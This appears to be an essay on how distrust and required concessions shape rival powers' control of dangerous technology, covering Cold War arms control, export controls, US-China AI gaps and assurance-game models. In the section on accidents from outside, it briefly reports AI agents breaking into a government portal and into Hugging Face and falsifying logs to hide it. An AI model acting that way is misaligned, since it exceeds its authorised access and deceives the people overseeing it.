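# Distrust and Concessions in the Joint Control of Dangerous Technology by Major Powers

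## What a technology control regime asks of rival powers

A technology control regime is a set of agreed rules, formal or informal, by which states limit, monitor or manage a dangerous technology. Some rules are written into treaties with inspectors and annexes. Others are unwritten habits, such as telling a neighbour about a missile test in advance, which may make a good regime if everyone relies on them. The word "regime" comes from the study of international politics, where Krasner, in *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (1982), defined it as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures "around which actors' expectations converge". Expectations matter most here, because a signed treaty is barely a regime if no party expects the others to honour it.

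In the twelfth century the Catholic Church tried to ban projectile weapons in fighting between Christians, and the Hague Convention of 1899 outlawed poison gas, bombs dropped from balloons and bullets that expand in the body. These rules governed conduct in war. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, dates a new era from 1945, when nuclear weapons led governments to conclude that they also had to control the spread of a technology in peacetime. The first attempt, the failed Baruch Plan of 1946, would have placed nuclear technology under international control through the United Nations. Test bans, a non-proliferation regime and conventions against biological and chemical weapons came later, and governments now argue about whether autonomous weapons, synthetic biology and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) need something similar.

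The states best able to build dangerous technology are usually rivals. The United States has to consider accepting shared limits with a government that it expects to exploit any opportunity, or opening its laboratories to that government, which expects much the same of the United States.

### Three kinds of regime

Regimes differ in whose conduct they restrict. Under supplier denial, the states that have a technology keep it from those that do not; the nuclear non-proliferation regime is an example. Under mutual limits, rivals restrain themselves, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted their defences against each other's missiles. Under joint accident management, rivals may keep every capability they have and cooperate only to prevent mishaps or contain them. An example is the channel for reporting AI incidents that Washington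 and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to set up, although the US Treasury Secretary did not say in November whether it was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for advanced AI.)

Supplier denial disadvantages outsiders most, and insiders have a reason to police it because their special status depends on it. Trager therefore considers it the most promising model for autonomous weapons, provided that abstaining states receive security guarantees. Mutual limits require sacrifices from the insiders themselves, and Trager argues that states generally do not agree to arms control that would weaken the strongest among them. The conventions on chemical and biological weapons fit this pattern, since some powerful states thought those weapons less effective than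 others they already had.

But the rule has exceptions. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and neither party was weak. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, explains such cases better. Some supporters of arms control want fewer weapons, some want a stable balance in which neither side gains by striking first, and some want an edge for their own side. Successful treaties, on this account, have given something to all of them. So powerful states will limit themselves if enough factions see a gain in it. This rule is less pessimistic than Trager's, but its condition is still hard to meet.

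### Five concessions

A concession is something of value that a state gives up to get an agreement. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) weighs concessions against the benefits of cooperation, which include saving money on weapons that neither side would then need and, above all, avoiding a crisis or war that an agreement might avert. Those benefits are hypothetical and lie in the future, while states have to make the concessions much sooner. Five concessions matter most for the control of dangerous technology.

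A state that is ahead has to accept limits on its lead. Suppose two rivals agree on a ceiling of 100 systems each when one has 90 and the other has 40. The leader can add only 10 systems, while its rival can add 60. Political scientists use the term "relative gains" for what a state gains from an agreement compared with what its rival gains. An unequal ceiling can preserve the leader's advantage, but it gives the follower a grievance. The naval agreements between the world wars allowed Japan six units of naval strength for every ten allowed to the United States and to Britain, and Japan later cheated.

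A control regime may also require states to open secret sites to a rival's inspectors. A promise to stop making something means little unless others can check it, but inspectors can also learn things useful to an attacker. Weisiger notes that much of the discussion of arms control is about how a state can prove its compliance without making itself easier to spy on. At the time of the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union refused strict monitoring backed by sanctions. Leaving inspection out has not worked well either. Trager explains that the Biological Weapons Convention has no monitoring provisions because states thought biological weapons less effective on the battlefield than chemical ones. The Soviet Union violated the convention on a large scale.

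One side also has to move first, and it may have to stop a programme, or merely propose talks, before it knows what the other will do. Even proposing talks is risky. Weisiger points out that a government that seems too eager for arms control invites its rival to demand something in return on another dispute. Hotlines have the same problem, because the more American officials stress the importance of one with Beijing, the better China can show resolve by leaving it unanswered. Restraint by one side may also achieve very little. In a directive, the US Department of Defense promises broad command and control over autonomous weapons, but Trager observes that the directive does nothing to restrict the technology's spread.

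A control regime may also require a power to share technology with a rival. The United States developed Permissive Action Links, locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation, and, according to Trager, shared the technology with the Soviet Union. This benefited the United States too, since Americans would have been the likely victims of an unauthorised Soviet launch. Other transfers have a more doubtful record. Critics of the non-proliferation regime contend that its bargain, peaceful nuclear technology in return for giving up weapons, has led some states to build bombs they would not otherwise have built.

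The remaining concession is political, because leaders who agree to arms control face opposition at home. Weisiger finds it hard to imagine an American president reaching an arms control agreement without a significant faction in Congress opposing it as a bad deal. In Russia, an official who wants to restore arms control must first overcome colleagues who would rather save it as a bargaining chip for negotiations over Ukraine.

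An agreement need not require all five concessions. A channel for reporting accidents lets a state keep its technological lead and needs no inspectors, but the state must still admit embarrassing things to a rival and defend the contact at home. Mutual limits on a technology that both sides value are likely to require most of the five.

### Distrust and conflict of interest

A state may refuse these concessions because of distrust or a conflict of interest, which people often confuse. Distrust is the belief that the other side would probably exploit restraint if it could. A conflict of interest exists when the two sides want different outcomes.

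Two rival states might each have made a pathogen for which no vaccine exists. An escape would kill their own people as well as the enemy's, and each would prefer that both destroy their stocks. But each thinks the other would keep a few vials. A state that destroyed its own stock would then face a hostile power with a weapon it could no longer match, so both keep theirs even though both want a ban. Game theorists can calculate how much suspicion it takes to prevent an agreement. A state that saw the pathogen as a way to make up for a weak army, however, would refuse the ban even if it trusted the other side completely.

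As a rough test, distrust is the obstacle to an agreement if both governments would accept it once each could see everything the other does. If either would still refuse, the two sides want different things, and one would have to offer the other something, because better inspection would not help. The answer is seldom clear in practice, because a state with a strong reason to want the weapon also has a strong reason to cheat, and its rival knows this. Distrust can also be justified, as it was for those who suspected the Soviet Union of ignoring the Biological Weapons Convention.

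### Danzig's case for working with opponents

*Technology Roulette* (2018), a report by former US Secretary of the Navy Richard Danzig for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives a reason why a state that is ahead might make these concessions. Danzig argued that technological superiority is different from security, and that pursuing superiority creates risks to security. He was writing for the national security community and did not ask it to stop seeking superiority, which he acknowledged, as CNAS put it when launching the report, to be an appropriate priority.

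Danzig's argument starts from the technologies, which are complex, opaque and novel, and which interact with one another. Experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and digital information systems suggests that such technologies will produce accidents, sabotage and effects that nobody designed. Deterrence, the usual justification for seeking superiority, works on people who are deciding whether to attack, so it cannot stop a virus from leaking from a laboratory or a program from misbehaving. Other states also acquire each innovation soon after it appears, and he expects many of them to have lower safety standards than the United States and less money to spend on meeting them. Once they copy an American advance, there are more places where something can go wrong. Harm from pathogens, AI systems, computer viruses and radiation may also cross borders.

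The United States can adopt some of the remedies on its own. Danzig wants its armed forces to plan for accidents as seriously as they plan for attacks, and to design systems from the start to fail safely and recover, because regaining control after everyone depends on a technology is very difficult and perhaps impossible. He has little confidence in keeping a human "in the loop" as a safeguard. But American design standards do not bind Russian or Chinese laboratories, so the United States must also take what Danzig calls the most demanding step, which is to help its opponents control their own technology through agreed reporting systems, shared controls, common contingency plans, norms and treaties.

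Reichberg (2022), in *Risks of Weaponry Integrated with Artificial Intelligence*, cites Danzig's comparison of cyber and AI tools with biological weapons, which can harm friends as well as enemies once released. Reichberg thinks rivals could agree on safety because every country wants to protect its own soldiers and citizens from unintended harm. Such harm could also be mistaken for an attack. In 2026, the American AI company OpenAI acknowledged that its autonomous agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thought it unclear how Washington or Beijing could assure the other, after a similar intrusion between them, that no deliberate attack was under way. If he is right, deterrence can make an accident worse, since a government that has promised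 to retaliate may do so in response to a malfunction.

Danzig acknowledges that working with opponents is difficult, and ends his summary by observing that relations between people are a greater challenge than relations with technologies. Part of the difficulty is domestic. In a passage from the full report, quoted in the blog post *Cypherpunks: The Vast Conflict* (2018), he complains that national security officials tend to hide these problems and avoid outsiders who might disrupt their work. Their programmes then have so few supporters that an accident or a leak can provoke an overreaction. Hiding failures from the public at home would also make it harder for an agency to report them to Beijing.

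The weakness in Danzig's argument is that, as he says himself, nobody can reliably estimate these risks, so it is hard to say how much of a lead would be worth giving up to reduce them. He has made a good case for joint accident management, which requires giving up little of the lead. He would need a further argument for mutual limits, which his mention of treaties leaves room for.

### The case for keeping the advantage

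People who oppose such agreements often believe that wars come mainly from aggressive states. On this view, peace depends on those states' opponents staying stronger, and an arms agreement is good only to the extent that it helps them do so. *The Purposes of Arms Control* treats this as a serious theory of how to prevent war, though it may look cynical. The theory implies that a peaceful leading power should seek stricter limits on its adversary than on itself, or equal limits on the weapons that suit the adversary best. An equal limit on the technology in which it leads would be close to the worst deal available.

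The deal is even worse for a state whose rival cheats, because it gives up a capability that the rival keeps. Germany and Japan broke their arms-control commitments between the world wars, and the Soviet Union later did so with biological weapons. Negotiating is also risky, because states often use arms talks to pursue competitive aims in the name of peace.

Danzig himself gives one of the better arguments for haste. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, an interview from July 2025, he described the advantage of moving first with AI in cybersecurity as "significant but perishable". The first mover can defend its own software before others attack it, and can plant exploits in an opponent's systems as a deterrent. If the advantage is perishable, a country that spends months negotiating over it may lose it. This does not contradict the 2018 report, but it shows how attractive a lead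 can be even to someone who has argued that a lead does not bring safety.

The blogger who quotes Danzig's report admires him but rejects his remedy. The blogger thinks that the world is in a race nobody can leave by slowing technology down, and that governments have little control over technology anyway, because a drone sold for taking selfies is almost identical to a military one. This is a fair objection to limits on cheap technology with both civilian and military uses. But it doesn't apply to much of what Danzig proposed, because rivals can report accidents and agree on contingency plans without slowing anything down.

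Trager argues that the bans on biological and chemical weapons mattered even though states violated them. His evidence is that only Syria had recently claimed to possess biological weapons, and that scientists could not admit to working on them. He concedes that nobody can be very confident about what states would have built without the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union cheated on a grand scale, but the ban may still have helped keep biological weapons rare.

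The weight given to the risk of cheating should depend on what the agreement gives away. A rival that cheats on a missile ceiling gains missiles, but one that conceals an accident under an agreement to exchange accident reports gains little unless the reports it receives reveal something about the other side's systems. Opponents of dialogue can reasonably worry that they would.

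## Why distrusted rivals have to take part

A state outside a technology control regime can defeat it by building or selling what the members have given up, or by having an accident that reaches them. A state that could do either on its own is a necessary party, because the regime fails without it. Most states are not necessary parties to most regimes. A country with no rocket industry, for example, can stay out of a missile treaty without weakening it. But a regime for advanced technology can rarely succeed without the states that have the best laboratories, and those states are often the ones that trust each other least.

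### Supply from outside

In AI, an outsider can supply the technology simply by publishing it. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, block users and withdraw the model, but anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, because its developer publishes its parameters. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model called GLM-5.2. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), tests by the companies Graphistry and Semgrep found that it matched leading American models at investigating cyberattacks and discovering software vulnerabilities.

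If Washington required American developers to offer their best hacking tools only to vetted customers, a criminal who was refused could download a Chinese model instead, and might save money. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, put the cost of one long simulated attack at about $85 with an American model, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with a model from another Chinese company, DeepSeek, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far. The safeguards on the Chinese models hardly hindered the testers.

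UK AISI also warns that release is permanent, because users can remove the safeguards and pass on copies that nobody can monitor. An agreement with China would have to come before a dangerous release, because afterwards the Chinese government would have no more control over the copies than the US government would.

### Accidents from outside

An example with invented numbers shows how much a rival's accidents can matter. Two countries each have one developer of a dangerous technology, and each developer has an independent 5% chance every year of causing a disaster that would harm both countries. The chance of a year without a disaster is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, so the chance of at least one disaster that year is 9.75%. Better safety practices could cut a developer's own risk to 1%.

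| Illustrative case | Chance of a disaster in a year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Neither developer improves | 9.75% | 64% |
| One cuts its risk to 1% | 5.95% | 46% |
| Both cut their risk to 1% | 1.99% | 18% |

A country that made its own developer perfectly safe would still face a 5% risk every year from its rival's. If its own developer's risk is already down to 1%, eliminating that risk would lower the joint risk by less than one percentage point, while cutting the rival's from 5% to 1% would lower it by almost four. So a country might do more for its own safety by helping its rival's engineers than by spending more on its own.

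These results depend heavily on what the rival does and how advanced it is. If the rival responded to the other country's caution by rushing ahead, raising its own risk to 9%, the joint risk would be 9.91%, slightly higher than if neither country had acted. But if the rival were so far behind that its technology carried a risk of only 0.5%, the careful country could cut the joint risk to about 1.5% by itself, and would have little reason to make concessions for the rival's cooperation.

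An AI developer's accident has already reached a foreign government's systems, in the breach of the Australian government portal. In another case in 2026, VOA reports, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform, during a safety exercise, and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. Neither incident was a disaster of the kind in the example, so they are little evidence of how likely one is. The developer in both cases was American, and Australia could not have prevented the portal breach by regulating Australian companies. China likewise cannot prevent accidents at American developers by regulating Chinese companies, so from Beijing's point of view the United States is a necessary party too.

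### What denial achieved in the Cold War

Like-minded states could try to keep a rival from getting the technology instead of persuading it to be careful. The United States and its allies tried this for 45 years through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. Its members, which included most of NATO and Japan, agreed on lists of technology they would not sell to the Soviet bloc, such as computers, telecommunications systems and machine tools. CoCom was not based on a treaty because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade. A sister body, ChinCom, applied even stricter limits to China after China entered the Korean War, according to the Jamestown Foundation (2023). ChinCom became part of CoCom in 1957.

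In *Hard Then, Harder Now* (*Texas National Security Review*, 2025), Lind and Mastanduno give the fullest recent assessment of CoCom as a precedent for dealing with China. They accept that the embargo plausibly delayed the Soviet Union but doubt that anyone can separate its effect from other causes. The estimates they cite are hard to reconcile. A former head of the Pentagon's export controls thought in 1978 that restrictions on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. The Pentagon later calculated that the lead in microelectronics had been 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s and had fallen to between four and six a decade later. If the Pentagon's figures are roughly right, the lead fell by about half while the embargo was in force.

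Espionage was a large part of the reason. By the early 1980s, about a thousand agents of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, were trying to steal foreign technology. The CIA's deputy director said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence had obtained about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology the Soviet Union had acquired. The members also weakened the embargo. In the 1970s they requested thousands of exceptions a year, and the Nixon administration allowed an American company to sell the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles.

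In the best-known violation, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had turned down earlier Soviet requests but reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment. A supplier outside a regime can tempt its members in the same way, since a firm that refuses to sell loses the business and the buyer gets the technology anyway.

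Keeping the allies' consent also required concessions. CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when Washington largely accepted its allies' preference for a short list of banned goods. In the early 1980s the United States wanted much broader restrictions. European governments were pursuing a pipeline project with the Soviet Union. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, Washington applied its sanctions to European companies as well as American ones. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, complained that her country had been "deeply wounded by a friend". European governments told their firms to ignore the embargo and honour their contracts, and the embargo barely affected the Soviet Union.

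Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet Union's main handicap was its own economy, which made poor use of the technology it acquired. The managers of one chemical plant had British exporters rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three turns counterclockwise. Chinese firms are much better at absorbing foreign technology and improving on it. China is also harder to isolate. Trade with the Soviet bloc never exceeded 10% of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

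The article is less persuasive when it suggests that export controls may be speeding up Chinese innovation. It cites successes such as DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, but nobody knows what Chinese firms would have built with unrestricted access to American chips. The article raises the same difficulty about CoCom. Its evidence supports the more modest conclusion that denial delays a rival but becomes more burdensome over time.

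Denial also does not make a rival more careful with the technology it already has. The United States seems to have understood this, since by Trager's account it shared its nuclear locks with Moscow while running CoCom.

### How far China trails in AI

Whether joint control of AI requires China's participation depends partly on how far behind China is. Published estimates range from "caught up" to about nine months behind. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers measure different things.

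The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single index of capability. On that index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a low of four and a high of 14. Epoch AI's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, compared with three in the organisation's October 2025 estimate. Because some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open, this four-month lag is not an update of the seven-month gap between Chinese and American models.

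UK AISI measures only hacking skill. It finds an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open one, then counts the months between their release dates. On a set of 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which the American company Anthropic had released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older, but the institute gives this result less weight because it has fewer of these simulations. It had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the Chinese models had been catching up.

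The method can measure a gap only after the follower reaches a level that the leader had already passed. In April 2026, two American models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had ever seen, and the institute's figures do not predict how long Chinese developers will need to match them. The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was five months behind on the institute's short hacking tasks, but about eight months behind in an evaluation across several fields by CAISI, the US government's testing centre for AI.

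In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which outperformed several leading American models in general rankings. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the six-to-12-month lead that had reassured American policymakers might have disappeared. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who titled his report on the model "China has caught up in frontier AI".

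But Kimi K3 did worse than the best American models in hacking tests. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company's network, while the best American models completed 28.5. It also failed all 41 tasks at the most severe level of another test, while the best models succeeded at 20.

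Later reports differ on whether China is catching up. In October a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst found that the best Chinese model was only 3% behind on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, compared with 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). But even a small gap in scores may take a long time to close if the remaining questions are the difficult ones. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited an Epoch AI estimate that recent Chinese models were six to seven months behind American ones. It reported that the gap might grow to nine months, as Washington made it harder to rent computing power and American companies stopped rivals from training on their models' outputs.

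Four to nine months seems a reasonable estimate of the lead, and nobody can be confident about whether it is growing. After a decade of Soviet theft, the Pentagon estimated that the United States still led in microelectronics by four to six years.

### Whether a lead is enough

Some people think China would not need to take part if the American lead were large enough. American companies have reached each new level of capability first, so they encounter its dangers first and can learn to handle them before a Chinese developer reaches the same level. UK AISI describes the gap as time to prepare, when defenders can use the best closed models to protect themselves. If the United States stayed far enough ahead, most of the danger would come from its own laboratories, as in the version of the worked example where the rival's risk is 0.5%.

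A bigger lead might also let Washington set the terms. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, says that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates talks. If China lost that hope, it might accept limits it would refuse today. The two governments' 2024 talks on AI in Geneva also give some reason not to hurry. The American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, but according to Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls.

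The other side replies that the lead is short and the harm is shared. Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that people can misuse a model to cause catastrophic harm anywhere, whether its developer is in San Francisco or Shenzhen. A model's danger depends much more on what it can do and how well its developer controls it than on its rank among other models. Kimi K3 was well behind the American frontier when UK AISI and CAISI tested it, yet in one of ten attempts it completed the whole simulated attack without human help. The simulation had no active defenders, so this is evidence of a threat only to small and poorly protected networks. But a follower that keeps improving will reach more dangerous levels a few months after the leader.

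A follower may also be less careful. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes GLM-5.2 as a few months behind the best American models in ability and much further behind in safety. But Singer reports that Shanghai AI Lab has built its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the lab's results similar to Anthropic's.

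How much a lead of a few months helps depends on the danger. A short lead can do lasting good against cyberattacks, because once a bank repairs a flaw in its software, attackers from any country can no longer use it. It helps much less against accidents that nobody yet knows how to prevent, because the follower may have the same problem before the leader finds a remedy. Nor does a short lead help much in setting terms, since Beijing has little reason to accept them while it can plausibly expect to catch up within a year. Relying on the lead would therefore require one much longer than any recent estimate, and CoCom's record suggests that this would be hard to sustain.

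None of this makes a broad agreement necessary. Singer wants the two governments to discuss how to test models for extreme risks, but he rejects both a grand bargain and any relaxation of chip controls in return for Chinese promises about safety. Still, a state that has to take part can ask for concessions in return, as the Chinese delegation tried to do in Geneva.

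## How distrust blocks agreements that both sides would prefer

Two governments can fail to reach an agreement even if both would gain from it and neither demands anything extra for taking part. The two states with the deadly pathogen each wanted both stocks destroyed, but each kept its own. Game theorists call this situation an assurance game, a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. Simple algebra shows how much the two sides can distrust each other before an agreement fails.

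### The assurance game

Suppose two rival states must each choose between restraint and racing ahead with a dangerous technology, and neither knows what the other will do. The table uses invented numbers to show how much one state values each outcome. The other state's payoffs are the same.

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains itself | 4 | 0 |
| State races | 3 | 2 |

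Mutual restraint is the best outcome for each state. Racing against a restrained rival is worth only 3, because the racer gains a lead but still bears the expense and the risk of accidents. A state that is sure its rival will hold back therefore does best to hold back too. If it is sure the rival will race, it does better to race, which is worth 2, compared with 0 for holding back. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, exploiting the other side is worth more than mutual restraint, so each side races whatever it expects the other to do, and trust doesn't help if they play only once.

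A state is usually unsure whether its rival will hold back. Let p be the probability that it will. Restraint is then worth 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ 2 + p, so p must be at least 2/3. This minimum is the trust threshold. A state that puts p at 60% will race, because racing is worth 2.6 and restraint only 2.4, even though it wants the agreement and thinks the rival would probably keep it.

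Now suppose satellites or inspectors would give early warning of cheating, so that an exploited state could partly recover and end up with 1 instead of 0. Restraint is then worth 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p. Racing is still worth 2 + p, so the threshold falls to 1/2. The state that was 60% confident now chooses restraint, although its rival is no more trustworthy than before.

Other changes to the payoffs also move the threshold.

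| Change to the original payoffs | Trust threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| Early warning raises the value of being exploited from 0 to 1 | 50% |
| A mutual race is more dangerous, and worth 1 instead of 2 | 50% |
| Exploiting the other side is worth 2 instead of 3 | 50% |
| Being exploited is a catastrophe, worth −4 instead of 0 | 86% |

Nobody can measure the real payoffs, and the amount of trust needed varies widely with the values assumed. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) applies the game to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at almost everything. If its table is read in the way that fits its argument, mutual restraint is worth 10, exploiting the other side 2, a mutual race 1 and being exploited 0. A side then does better to hold back if it sees more than a 1/9 chance, or 11%, that the other will too. But the paper also describes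 a US government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and considers a Chinese one just as bad as losing control. Such a government would hold back only if it were at least 90% sure that China would too, a level of trust that almost no real government would have.

### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains how states that want only to be safe can come to fear each other. Many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less secure, a problem Jervis called the security dilemma. For example, the navy that Britain needed to keep its shipping lanes open could also raid other countries' coasts and seize their colonies, whatever Britain intended.

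In Jervis's view, the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. States that can survive being cheated can wait to see what a rival does. When Americans debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, its opponents thought the United States had a large enough margin of safety to survive a temporary Soviet lead, while its supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly be a catastrophe. The two groups could have disagreed about the bomb even if they had agreed completely about Soviet intentions.

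The dilemma is worse when officials do not notice it. They assume that everybody knows their weapons are defensive, so they take any objection as proof of hostility. Jervis cites a British Army memorandum of 1903 about a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It recommended building a line, and it covered what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did and if both did, but not if neither did.

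Some writers see the same mistake in AI policy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that only the US government seems so far to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence, and that it could provoke the Chinese government into one. That may be true of the two governments, but the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion, so American officials have some reason to worry about a Chinese effort.

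Understanding the dilemma can also mislead governments. Jervis blamed it in part for British policy in the 1930s, when a government determined not to repeat the mistakes that led to the First World War treated Hitler as an insecure leader with limited grievances. A rival that is harmless today may also become dangerous. In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, Jervis points out that states cannot credibly guarantee that they will stay peaceful, partly because new leaders may want different things.

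### How a state can earn trust

Any government can announce peaceful intentions, including an aggressor. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) argues that a gesture is more convincing than an announcement only if a trustworthy state would risk it for the sake of cooperation and an untrustworthy one would not. He applied the theory to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who announced in 1988 that he would cut his armed forces by half a million and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A leader planning to invade Western Europe would have wanted to keep those divisions.

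The payoffs from the assurance game show how this could work. Suppose each state thinks there is only a one-in-three chance that the other is trustworthy. That is below the two-thirds threshold, so both would reject the main agreement if they had to decide now. Instead they try a smaller agreement first, with the same payoffs scaled down. If both keep it, they go on to the main agreement, but if either breaks it, both race from then on. An untrustworthy state has the same payoffs as a trustworthy one, except that it values exploiting the other's restraint at 4 and mutual restraint at 3, so it would cheat on the main agreement.

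The next table gives each type's total expected payoff over the two stages. It assumes that each state expects a trustworthy rival to keep the small agreement and an untrustworthy one to break it.

| Size of the small agreement compared with the main one | Trustworthy state keeps it / breaks it | Untrustworthy state keeps it / breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.93 / 2.47 | 2.87 / 2.53 |
| 50% | 3.33 / 3.17 | 3.17 / 3.33 |
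| 100% | 4.00 / 4.33 | 3.67 / 4.67 |

When a first agreement is worth 20% of the main one, an untrustworthy state also keeps it, hoping for a better opportunity to cheat later, so keeping it doesn't show that a state is trustworthy. When the first agreement is as large as the main one, even a trustworthy state finds it too risky. At 50%, only a trustworthy state keeps the first agreement, and two such states can then move on to the main one with confidence.

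Kydd later argued that two trustworthy states can always find a suitable first step, however little they trust each other. This is true with these payoffs, but the range of suitable steps shrinks quickly as trust falls. If each state sees a one-in-three chance that the other is trustworthy, the first agreement can be worth anywhere between 40% and 67% of the main one. If each sees a one-in-ten chance, it has to be worth between about 10.5% and 11.8%. Negotiators could not judge the value of a missile ceiling or a laboratory visit that precisely.

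In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested the theory on 321 people, nearly all of them students, who played a two-round version for small sums of money. The software randomly made each player benign or hostile and showed them the odds that their partner was benign. As Kydd's model predicts, pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second round when the stakes in the first had been moderate. Riskier cooperation was also better evidence that a player was benign. Benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest.

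But the players cooperated much less than the model predicts, and low initial trust did lasting damage. When the chance of a benign partner was one in three, pairs of benign players failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time, even at moderate stakes. Students playing for a dollar are a poor model for governments, which have intelligence services and years to decide. Still, the experiment was designed to favour cooperation, and the players knew the exact odds and payoffs, which no government does.

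### The record behind American distrust

American officials distrust arms control agreements before negotiations begin, in large part because of how Moscow and Beijing have treated earlier promises.

Under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, the Soviet Union promised never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. Soon afterwards it expanded its secret programme through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. Defectors described the programme to Western governments from 1989, and the Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. In 1994 the biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. There is little doubt about the violation,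 but estimates of the programme's size depend heavily on the defectors' accounts.

The case of the 9M729 is almost as strong. Russia inherited the Soviet Union's obligations under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The treaty's ban on land-based missiles began at a range of 500 kilometres and covered flight tests as well as possession. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating the ban by testing a cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. American intelligence officials said that Russia had tried to disguise what the missile was by testing it over more than 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some other missiles, and over shorter distances from a mobile one.

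Russia at first denied that the 9M729 missile existed. It later displayed what it said was the missile's launch container and claimed a maximum range of 480 kilometres. It also accused the United States of violations, mainly for installing missile-interceptor launchers in Romania that Russia said could fire cruise missiles. NATO members endorsed the American finding in December 2018, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019. The United States has never published the flight data, so outsiders must rely partly on the judgment of governments that saw the intelligence.

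The only one of the three cases that concerns China is also the least certain. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies, or knowingly support such theft. The following year, the security company FireEye reported a steep fall in intrusions by suspected Chinese groups, but the fall had begun in 2014, before the agreement. Another security company, CrowdStrike, reported attempts to break into American technology and pharmaceutical firms within weeks of the deal. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security, and US officials said the campaign broke the 2015 promise. China denied it, and neither man has stood trial.

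There is good evidence that Chinese hackers went on stealing from American companies. It is much harder to prove that the Chinese government broke the agreement, which allowed espionage for national security and prohibited theft only for commercial advantage. Investigators can often trace an intrusion to a government agency without knowing why the agency wanted the files. When an agreement prohibits a purpose rather than an observable act, both sides are likely to believe that they are in the right.

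### The record behind distrust of the United States

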